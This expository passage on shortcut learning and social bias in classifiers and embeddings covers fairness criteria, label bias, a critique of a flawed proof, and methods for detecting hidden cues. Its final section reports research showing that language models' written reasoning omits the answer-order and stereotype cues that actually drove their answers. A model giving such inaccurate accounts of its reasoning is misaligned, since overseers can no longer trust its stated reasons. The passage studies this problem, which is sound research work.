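If both kinds of shortcut have the same cause, a change to the learning method should affect them in the same direction. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested one such change on text. A *discriminative* classifier learns the probability of each label given the text. A *generative* classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, and then picks the label under which the text is most likely:

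ŷ = argmax over y of P(x | y)

Kasa and colleagues found that generative classifiers were more prone to both an innocuous shortcut and a social one. Some earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that these classifiers are less prone to shortcuts.

The innocuous shortcut was writing style. A language model rewrote positive film reviews in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English, and this pairing held for a varying share of the training reviews. When it held for 90% of them, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and about 27% for a discriminative one built on BERT. GPT-2 and BERT are small language models from 2019 and 2018. The social shortcut was the link between identity words and toxicity in CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy was 32.8% for the pretrained generative classifier and 44.8% for the discriminative one.

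This is probably because a generative classifier has to model everything in the text. If slang is common in positive reviews, it becomes part of the classifier's model of a positive review, and identity words can become part of its model of a toxic comment in the same way. A discriminative classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help it separate the labels.

The smallest generative model scored 0% in its worst group on CivilComments, but this result deserves less weight than it seems to. Its other scores exactly match those of a model that calls every comment non-toxic, and such a model has learned nothing about identity words. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and original training, so the learning method may not account for the whole gap between them. However, Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial data with two networks of nearly equal size. The text experiments tested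 only one shortcut of each kind, so the parallel is only suggestive.

### Flowers, names and occupations

Models can also absorb both kinds of association without labels. A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, computed from the words that tend to appear nearby. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined a widely used set of these vectors, built from 840 billion words and symbols of web text. They modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair one set of words with another.

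The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. The association of a single word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

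s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.3 to the pleasant words and 0.1 to the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.2. The *effect size* compares the two target sets, in units of the standard deviation across all the target words:

d = [mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B)] / std over w in X ∪ Y of s(w, A, B)

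The largest possible value is 2. To check that a result isn't due to chance, the researchers computed how often a random division of the target words into two equal sets would produce as large a difference. Some of their results were:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 |
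| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 |

The same formula found a harmless preference for flowers over insects and a racial bias in favor of European American names, in the same vectors and at nearly the same strength. A close variant of the test also recovered facts about employment. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women.

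But similar effect sizes don't mean the underlying associations are alike. The formula subtracts one average from another, so it gives a high score if instruments are associated with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, but also if both are associated with pleasant words, one more strongly than the other. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that these cases call for different interpretations and that the effect size alone can't distinguish them. The test also measures only associations in the vectors, which a system using those vectors may or may not act on.

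In the paper's earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) call prejudice a special case of bias that is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". They infer that no algorithm could eliminate prejudice without knowledge of the society in question.

Like the older word embeddings, language models learn from the statistics of human text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) discusses societal biases and spurious correlations under one heading, as effects of a model's training text. These statistics also affected a task that has nothing to do with people. In the paper's tests, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

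### When models exaggerate the data

The classifier for nurses and mechanics exaggerates the pattern in its data. Gender matches occupation in 95% of the training photographs and in 100% of the model's answers. Researchers call this *bias amplification*. The bird classifier does the same with water, and in both cases it happens because the model chooses the likelier answer every time. Amplification is therefore not a reason to think that social bias is special, even though a model that exaggerates a stereotype can seem to add a prejudice of its own.

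Models don't always amplify bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments and found that amplification seems to occur mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the class the model is meant to predict. This closely resembles what Hermann and colleagues later found for abstract features and coloured shapes. Amplification also varied with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, the amount of training data, and the stage of training, so two models trained on the same photographs can show different amounts of bias.

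A shortage of data can cause amplification in another way. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found that gradient descent gives too much weight to moderately predictive features when it has too few examples. Removing selected features reduced the bias without lowering accuracy. They also found that some bias can't be removed without losing accuracy, as with the background rule in the thousand photographs.

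*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) tries to explain such findings with one mathematical model, whose variables include the number of parameters, the imbalance between groups and the noise in the labels. Its first example of a harmful dataset bias is the pneumonia classifier that worked only for certain hospitals. The theory has no separate term for social groups, and the experiments so far give little reason to add one.

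### Sound labels and a visible attribute

The case for a shared mechanism is strong, but it covers only some social biases, because the mechanism requires an attribute that the model can detect and that correlates with the label. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the data held no such correlation, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that this is expected from the definition. It also cites theoretical work in which a model treats two groups unequally without any spurious correlation, because one group's examples vary more or lie further from the average. A model could do worse on such a group without using group membership as a cue.

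The argument also depends on the labels being correct. Everyone labeled a nurse in the thousand photographs is a nurse, and the XOR proof allows no label errors, so whenever the model is wrong, its prediction differs from the label. But if the labels record whom an employer hired, and the employer turned down qualified women, a model that predicts the labels perfectly will predict rejection for the same women, and the loss will not count those predictions as errors.

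## Where the causes differ: labels, base rates and causal structure

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues, and half of each group is qualified. The employer accepts all 500 qualified Greens but only 300 of the 500 qualified Blues, and rejects every unqualified applicant. A developer then trains a model to predict these decisions.

| | Greens | Blues |
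|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and rejected | 0 | 200 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 500 | 500 |

A model that copies the decisions is 100% accurate on the accepted and the rejected people in both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. But it also rejects 200 qualified people. The cause is *label bias*, meaning errors in the recorded labels that depend on a person's group, and fitting such labels more closely doesn't make a model fairer.

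### Two criteria that disagree

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions in each group. With Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the attribute, here a person's group, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue)

The copying model accepts 50% of the Greens and 30% of the Blues, so it misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. *Equalized odds* instead compares people who have the same recorded label Y, and requires equal error rates among them:

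P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = green) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = blue), for y = 0 and y = 1

The copying model makes no errors on the recorded labels in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

Demographic parity looks like the better test here only because we know who is qualified. A second employer might have 500 qualified Greens and 300 qualified Blues, and accept all of them and nobody else. Both employers' records would show 500 Greens and 300 Blues accepted. A model that copies the second employer would make the right decision about every applicant but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

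Demographic parity would make no sense for birds. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the photographs with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds show waterbirds, so a perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" at those two different rates.

You can't generally get around the choice by asking for both. Let t be the share of positive examples that a model gets right and u the share of negative examples that it wrongly calls positive. Under equalized odds, t and u are the same in both groups. If the shares of positive labels (the *base rates*) are p_green and p_blue, the gap in demographic parity is

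(t − u) · (p_green − p_blue)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = u, and a model with t = u can't tell positive examples from negative ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Knowing how a dataset came to be biased would help with the choice. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this can happen with medical images. It distinguishes a patient's true condition Z, such as having a disease, from the recorded label Y, and divides the image X into features that the condition causes, X_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. The dataset is unbiased if X_A doesn't help predict Y once you know X_Z. It can become biased if the patient's group is linked to the condition, to how the condition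 appears in the image, or to how it is labelled.

The formulas in the table come from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), and the examples come from the earlier paper.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Acceptable example | Objectionable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P(Z \| A), how common the condition is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
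| Presentation | P(X_Z \| Z, A), how the condition looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | P(Y \| Z, A), how people or programs label it | Doctors consider age when they decide between osteoporosis and similar diseases | A program labels scans from written reports and reads some languages better than others |

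The Waterbirds dataset has a prevalence disparity, because waterbirds appear more often on water but a gull looks the same on either background. Jones and colleagues regard resampling as theoretically sound for objectionable disparities of this kind. They know of no general remedy for presentation disparities except collecting better data, and annotation disparities may require relabeling the data. Resampling wouldn't help the 200 rejected Blues much, for instance, because their labels would still train the model to reject them, however often they appeared in the data.

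A remedy that works on Waterbirds has therefore been shown to work on only one of the three kinds. The kinds don't exactly match the division between innocuous and social, though. Unequal access to clinics is a social problem with much the same statistical structure as Waterbirds, so there is good reason to expect some of the same remedies to work on it.

Jones and colleagues point out that the two examples in each row can produce indistinguishable data, and that any training set fits opposing causal accounts that call for different metrics and fixes. To tell acceptable disparities from objectionable ones, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting where the model might run and asking whether the link would persist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's would persist, so a model should use it. This approach turns every fairness problem into one of generalizing to new data, like recognizing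 birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. But somebody has to decide what the unbiased setting looks like, and Jones and colleagues recommend asking a medical ethicist.

### How wrong labels get into a model

The hiring model can copy the employer exactly only if something in the applications, such as a career break, separates the 300 accepted Blues from the 200 rejected ones. Suppose nothing does. What the model learns then depends on whether it can tell the groups apart, as Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show with a standard identity:

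p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The last factor, p(a | x), is the probability of each group given the input. If the applications reveal the group, the model learns that a qualified Green has a 100% chance of acceptance and a qualified Blue a 60% chance. If they don't, it learns the average, 80%, for every qualified applicant. A model that accepts anyone with a predicted chance above 50% would accept every qualified applicant in either case, and it would be fairer than the employer.

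This would change if the employer were more biased and had accepted only 200 of the 500 qualified Blues. A model with access to group membership would then estimate their chance at 40% and reject them all, while a model without it would estimate everyone's chance at 70% and accept them all.

Jones and Glocker tested this on 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute. In each, they chose one group and relabelled a random 25% of its sick patients as healthy. They trained disease classifiers on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. They also measured how well a network could identify the group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where this AUC was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the groups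 became easier to tell apart.

Relabelling 25% of sick patients as healthy can change the most likely answer, even though the other 75% keep the correct label. If a scan indicates a 60% chance of disease, it would carry the label "sick" only 45% of the time after the relabelling, so "healthy" would become the more likely label.

A model can learn both label bias and the background shortcut more easily when the attribute is easy to detect, much as Hall and colleagues found for bias amplification. The correlation between background and species stops helping in new photographs, but a model that reproduces label bias will still score well against new labels from the same employer.

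Wrong labels may also do more damage than having few examples from a group, which is the usual concern in work on worst-group accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that switching some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data.

Corrupted labels can also distort measurements of the harm they cause. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline regions of images, including face photos from CelebA. When label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, so a developer who had only those labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer. Measured against the correct labels, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

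### Groups that really differ

Even with perfect labels, a gap in accuracy between groups doesn't have to mean that the model is at fault. Suppose a given blood test result implies the same risk of disease in every group. In one group, half the patients have results that imply a 5% risk and the other half a 95% risk. In another group, the risks are 40% and 60%. The best possible model that uses this test is right 95% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second, even though it doesn't use group membership. Further training can't close the gap except by making the model worse for the first group, though a more informative test might.

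Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when to expect such gaps by analyzing the best possible predictor under several causal structures. That predictor is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds under only one of them, in which the groups differ in base rate but people with the same condition have the same distribution of features in every group. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the model doesn't receive the group as an input. The researchers conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real disparities.

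Real disparities can still be harmful. A group may have a higher rate of disease because of poverty or pollution, and a model that predicts the disease accurately could lead to worse treatment for that group. Pfohl and colleagues judge fairness by how a policy that uses the model affects people, and they assume that accurate prediction serves the policy's aims. That assumption fails for the first employer, because predicting the decisions accurately does not help the employer hire qualified people.

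### Attributes that change everything else

A third criterion asks about individuals instead of groups. A model f satisfies *counterfactual invariance* if its output stays the same when only the attribute changes:

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), for all values a and a′ of the attribute

X(a) is the input as it would be if the attribute had the value a. For a bird photo, a developer can produce X(a) by pasting the same gull onto a different background. When the attribute is race or sex, the condition that a model's prediction be the same for every value of a is called *counterfactual fairness*.

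In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) explain why counterfactuals are harder to define for people than for gulls. They imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend, based on where he has lived, his jobs and his criminal record. What his file would contain if he were White depends on what else we imagine changing. He could have been born to White parents, or his own parents could have been White. He might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one, and gone to a different school. Anthis and Veitch don't try to settle which comparison is right.

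Features such as Bob's neighbourhood can act as *proxies*, which carry information about an attribute even after a developer deletes the attribute itself. Some proxies also affect the outcome. For example, race might affect who gets a steady job, and having one might reduce the chance of another crime. The background in Waterbirds is much simpler because it has no effect on the bird, so a model can ignore it without losing anything it needs. If a model that predicts crime ignored everything race has influenced, it might have little left to use.

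Some correlations with a social attribute come only from the way people assemble a dataset. Suppose equal numbers of men and women were alive in 1850 and in 2000, and an encyclopedia covers 10 men from each year but one woman from 1850 and five from 2000. Women then make up 9% of the entries for 1850 and 33% for 2000. A model trained on the encyclopedia could learn that early dates predict men, although date and gender are unrelated in the population as a whole. Statisticians call this *selection bias*.

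McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more data. She gave them sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", and varied the year from 1801 to 2011. Both models assigned female pronouns a higher probability for later years, with a correlation above 0.75. McMilin's explanation is that Wikipedia, which both models were trained on, covers people who had access to resources, and women's access has grown over time.

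A second test also suggests that the data are responsible. RoBERTa's training data, unlike BERT's, included web pages shared on Reddit, where forums differ in how many women take part. RoBERTa's correlation between forum names and gender was roughly five to ten times as strong as BERT's. But the models differ in other ways too, and McMilin says the comparison needs more robust testing.

These gender correlations have nearly the same origin as the one in Waterbirds, since in both cases data collection creates a link that doesn't exist in the wider world. The link between gender and nursing, by contrast, exists in the workforce.

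### Whether the text causes the label

A developer usually can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody can observe how Bob's life would otherwise have gone. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives what this invariance implies for observable data. The implications depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

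Take a model that predicts the star rating of a film from a written review. The reviewer has an opinion first and then writes text to explain it, so the label causes the text. This is called *anti-causal* prediction. Suppose the attribute is the film's genre, and comedies get higher ratings in the data. A model that ignores genre and responds only to the reviewer's opinion will still predict higher ratings for comedies, because opinions of them are more favourable. Among reviews with the same rating, however, its predictions shouldn't vary with genre. The condition that fits is equalized odds:

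f(X) ⊥ A | Y

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among examples with the same".

Now take a model that predicts whether shoppers will mark a product review as helpful. They vote after reading it, so the text causes the label. The attribute is whether the review is positive. Suppose book reviews tend to be more positive, and book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. The type of product is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the attribute and the label. A model that looks only at how detailed a review is, where detail has nothing to do with sentiment, gives positive and negative reviews the same scores on average. The condition that fits is demographic parity:

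f(X) ⊥ A

That model would fail equalized odds. A review that gets helpful votes despite having little detail is probably a book review, and so probably positive. So among the helpful reviews, the positive ones have less detail on average and get lower scores from the model. The failure comes from comparing reviews with the same label, not from a flaw in the model.

Equalized odds is also the right condition when the text causes the label but the correlation comes from selection, provided the correlation is *purely spurious*. This means that once you know the attribute, the parts of the text it influences add no information about the label.

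Veitch and colleagues classify MultiNLI as anti-causal because crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. By the same reasoning, CivilComments seems to be causal, since annotators rated comments that already existed. Borkan and colleagues list both the mix of commenters and the selection of comments as possible sources of its skew, so it isn't clear which condition fits. Researchers routinely run the same method on both benchmarks, even though the two may require different conditions.

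When Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other, the wrong penalty made one set of models more sensitive to sentiment. Even satisfying the right condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because a model can meet the condition on average over a dataset without being invariant on every example.

The direction of causation doesn't depend on whether a correlation is innocuous or social. Sentiment and genre don't concern groups of people, yet the right way to handle each depends on how the labels arose. The same analysis would apply if a developer replaced sentiment with the reviewer's gender.

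### When fairness and robustness coincide

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, identify a case in which being fair to groups and being robust to a changed correlation are nearly the same thing. Their measure of robustness is *risk invariance*: a model's average loss stays the same when the correlation between label and attribute changes. For a binary attribute, the average loss is

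R = Σ_y P(y) · [P(A = 0 | y) · R₀y + P(A = 1 | y) · R₁y]

R₀y and R₁y are the losses on people with label y in the two groups. A stronger form of equalized odds, called *separation*, requires the model's scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. R₀y and R₁y are then equal, so the average loss on people with label y doesn't depend on how they divide between the groups. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best risk-invariant model satisfies separation.

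They tested this on chest X-rays. In their training data, women made up 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. They then varied the correlation between sex and pneumonia across six test sets. An ordinary network did best when the test set matched the training data and did worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. Models whose losses varied less across the test sets came closer to equalized odds. When they trained a model towards demographic parity, it relied on sex in the opposite direction.

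The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that sex doesn't alter how pneumonia looks, and that the training data include every combination of label and attribute found in the test data. In Jones and colleagues' terms, this is a prevalence disparity, as in Waterbirds. Makar and D'Amour give heart conditions as a counterexample to the second assumption, because these conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

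Anthis and Veitch extend the analysis to other sources of bias. If selection depends on the label and the attribute, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. If selection depends on the input and the attribute, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to *calibration*, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in each group. If the labels contain errors that depend on the group, it is equivalent to demographic parity. In their example of the last case, race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one. All three results assume that the correlation is purely spurious.

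They also prove that when selection causes the bias, the counterfactually fair model that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate model on unbiased data. For selection on the label, this result requires the overall base rate to stay the same. The usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy then disappears, as it does for a bird classifier tested on balanced backgrounds. The proof does not cover label errors, because the training data contain only the wrong labels.

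A counterfactually fair model can still do better in that case. Anthis and Veitch build one by averaging the predictions for each value of the attribute, weighted by group size. With the first employer, a qualified person has a predicted chance of 100% as a Green and 60% as a Blue, so every qualified person gets 80%. In a simulation based on a dataset of incomes, they introduced label errors for one artificial group:

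| Model | Accuracy on biased data | Accuracy on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Omits the attribute | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| Averages over the attribute | 77.0% | 82.0% |

Fairness appears to lower accuracy by almost six points on the biased data, but it raises accuracy by nearly two points on the unbiased data. The averaging model also had almost no gap in demographic parity but a 9-point gap in equalized odds, so a developer who tested it for equalized odds would have rejected the best of the three models.

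### One number for both problems

Mehta makes the strongest claim that the two problems are equivalent. Mehta's measure of bias, I(Ŷ; A | Y), is zero exactly when the prediction is independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. This condition is equalized odds, so the measure also does not detect bias in the labels. The model that copies the first employer scores zero bias while it rejects 200 qualified people.

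A classifier that flips a coin also has a bias score of zero. So does one that gives every input the same answer, since its answer doesn't depend on the input. The second classifier is worse because it gets every example with a different label wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. This happened on MultiNLI when Veitch and colleagues made their penalty too strong.

According to Mehta's main theorem, if a single model's bias scores on two problems differ by at most ε, its worst-group accuracy should differ by no more than a constant times √ε/η, where η measures how much the two sets of inputs overlap. But a hiring model could predict every label correctly at one firm and be wrong about 40% of the people with each label in every group at another. Both bias scores would then be zero, so the theorem implies equal worst-group accuracy, yet it is 100% at the first firm and 60% at the second.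 This can happen even when the inputs overlap by 60%, well above the 20% that Mehta gives as a typical minimum.

The proof goes wrong at its first step, which uses *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate: if the label is still uncertain after you see the prediction, the predictor must make at least a certain share of mistakes. Mehta uses it to give a maximum:

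worst-group error ≤ [H(Y | A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y)] / log 2

H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the label once you know the group. If 10% of the labels are positive in each group, the right-hand side is 0.47 for a classifier that always answers "no". Its error should therefore be at most 47% in any group, but it is wrong about every positive example. A later step introduces √ε without deriving it from the line before.

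The score can still show that a model relies on an attribute if the labels are correct and the developer also checks accuracy. Mehta acknowledges that the equivalence can fail, for example when a supposedly spurious feature actually causes the label, but does not list labels that are wrong for one group among the exceptions.

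## Whether the same tests find both

Mehta's score and worst-group accuracy both rely on the recorded labels. Some other tests require the developer to name the suspected cue in advance, and some require a way to change one feature of an input while leaving the rest alone. These requirements can be easier to meet for a background than for a person's race, so a test might detect one shortcut and miss the other even if the model uses both in the same way.

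| Test | Must someone name the cue first? | Does it depend on correct labels? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Yes | Yes | Enough examples of every group |
| Paired inputs | Yes | No | An edit that changes only the cue |
| Clustering of heatmaps | No | No | A person who recognises what each cluster has in common |
| Automatic search | No | In some versions | A language model that thinks of the cue, and an edit that changes only the cue |

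### Counting errors group by group

Measuring accuracy by group works the same way for backgrounds and genders once the developer has labelled every example with the relevant attribute. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) object in *ShortcutProbe* that this labelling takes expert knowledge and a lot of labour, and that it misses subtle cues, such as a few particular pixels.

Accuracy on rare groups is hard to measure even when group membership is recorded. Delzer and Bender trained networks on small datasets that left only two validation images in each of the rarest groups, so accuracy on those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For a network that classified hair as blond or not, worst-group accuracy was 50% on the validation images and 38% on a much larger test set.

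Zheng and colleagues try to do without group records. They collect held-out examples that a model puts in the same class, some correctly and some not. If the model calls both a gull and a sparrow "waterbird", its internal representations of the two photographs may share something, such as water. Let v be the list of numbers that represents a photograph just before the network's last layer. The method looks for a few directions, the columns of a matrix A, and keeps only the part of v that lies along them:

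s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training chooses A so that s stays close to v and still produces the model's answer on its own. The procedure doesn't refer to backgrounds or people, but it uses the recorded labels to separate correct answers from mistakes, so it can't reveal label bias. The result is a list of numbers, and somebody still has to work out whether it stands for water or for gender.

### Changing one thing at a time

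A paired test needs no labels. The tester makes two versions of an input that differ only in the suspected cue and checks whether the model's decision changes. If the hiring model rejects a qualified Blue applicant but accepts the same application from a Green one, the test has found the bias that a worst-group accuracy of 100% did not show.

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. It makes the same decision about both versions in 915 pairs, accepts only the woman in 60 and accepts only the man in 25. The acceptance rates differ by (60 − 25)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. *McNemar's test* uses only the 85 pairs where the decisions differ. A fair coin tossed 85 times would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 25 about twice in 10,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The calculation would be the same for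 pairs of gull photos that differ only in background.

Making the pairs is the hard part. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one language model write pairs of résumés and another judge whether each pair differed only in the intended way. Adding or removing pronouns after a candidate's name passed every time. Edits meant to make a candidate look older never passed, because they also changed how much experience the candidate had. Edits meant to change a résumé's length passed only 10% of the time, because they added or removed accomplishments. Age is a social attribute and length is an innocuous one, so the difficulty doesn't depend on which kind of attribute is being tested.

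An edit can also change too little. If a tester changed only the stated race in the file of Bob, the defendant in Anthis and Veitch's example, a model that reacts to his neighbourhood would still pass. Images raise the same problem, because gender affects many parts of a face at once, and nobody can retake a patient's X-ray with the patient's sex changed.

Delzer and Bender describe programs that search for the smallest realistic change to a photograph that flips a model's answer. In one example, the program changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. Nobody has to name the watermark beforehand, but someone has to look at the altered photograph and decide whether the person in it is smiling.

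### Clustering the model's heatmaps

*Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, also starts without a list of suspects. It begins with a heatmap for each image that shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's answer. One way to compute the heatmap is to start from the output score and pass it backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

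R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the output score. SpRAy then computes the similarity between heatmaps h_i and h_j,

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and it groups images with similar heatmaps. A person inspects the clusters. If a smile classifier's heatmaps highlight the mouth in one cluster and a watermark in another, the classifier has learned two rules, and only one of them has to do with smiling.

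Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a hard test, with datasets of 1,000 images in which only 2% of each class went against the shortcut. They measured how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group belonged there:

| Shortcut | Task | Correct assignments in the two rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Brightness of a small square | 100% and 82% |
| Boldness of a watermark | Smiling or not | 20% and 58% |
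| Gender | Blond or not | No usable clusters |

Only six of the 30 images that SpRAy grouped together (20%) belonged in the group. In the blond-hair photographs, the clusters often formed around background colour instead of gender.

SpRAy also missed some innocuous cues. It produced no usable clusters for the watermark in a second version of the dataset, where only one group was rare. In images of tissue from two hospitals, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them but missed the difference in colour between the hospitals. Gender is probably hard to find because it shows in many features, such as beards, make-up and eyebrows. Another possible reason is that the network seems to have relied on gender less. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% with gender as the shortcut, compared with 7% for the watermark and 2% for brightness.

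SpRAy doesn't remove the need for prior knowledge, either. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

### Letting a language model name the suspects

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The pipeline runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of that data.

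A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so the next step is a paired test. A language model edits an example to remove the pattern while preserving its meaning, and a second language model checks the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

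If the average is clearly negative, the classifier depends on the pattern.

They ran this procedure on both text benchmarks. On MultiNLI it found ten patterns, including negation words, word overlap between the two sentences, and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither network relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

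On CivilComments the procedure found ten more patterns. Six contained identity terms, covering six of the benchmark's eight identities. Both classifiers relied on all ten patterns in tests where edits could remove several at once, and BERT relied on nine when the patterns were tested individually. A simple count of the words most associated with toxicity found none of the eight identities, because its top ten words were all insults.

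The patterns also helped improve the model. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups built from nine of them raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

This is good evidence that one procedure can find both a negation shortcut and an identity shortcut. But the procedure missed the other two identities, male and female, so a developer who relied on it alone would have had no warning of a gender bias. It also can't find a shortcut that can't be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples, and a writer's style might show their background.

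### Cues missing from the stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a simpler test is to read that reasoning and look for bad reasons. Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that this test can fail for both kinds of cue. When they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A", models chose "A" more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it. On questions that invited a social stereotype, models followed the stereotype without mentioning it in their explanations.

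Turpin and colleagues chose those cues themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline that searches for such cues automatically, and they tested it on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It works in five steps:

1. The pipeline sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without the tested model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision. For each concept it suggests one edit that adds it and one that removes it.
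2. A language model writes both versions of each application, and a judge model checks a sample of the pairs. The pipeline drops a concept unless at least 75% of its pairs isolate the change. This removed 235 of 556 concepts.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a concept as a reason more than 30% of the time, the pipeline drops the concept, because the model isn't hiding it.
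4. The tested model decides on the edited pairs, beginning with about 200 and doubling the number at each stage. McNemar's test compares the decisions.
5. The pipeline looks at the pairs where the decision changed and drops the concept if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them. It repeats this check at every stage.

Testing many concepts at several stages creates many chances for a false alarm. To control this, the pipeline divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts, which gives a stricter threshold α′. After a fraction t of the applications, it stops and reports a concept only if the p-value is below

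α_t = 2 · [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

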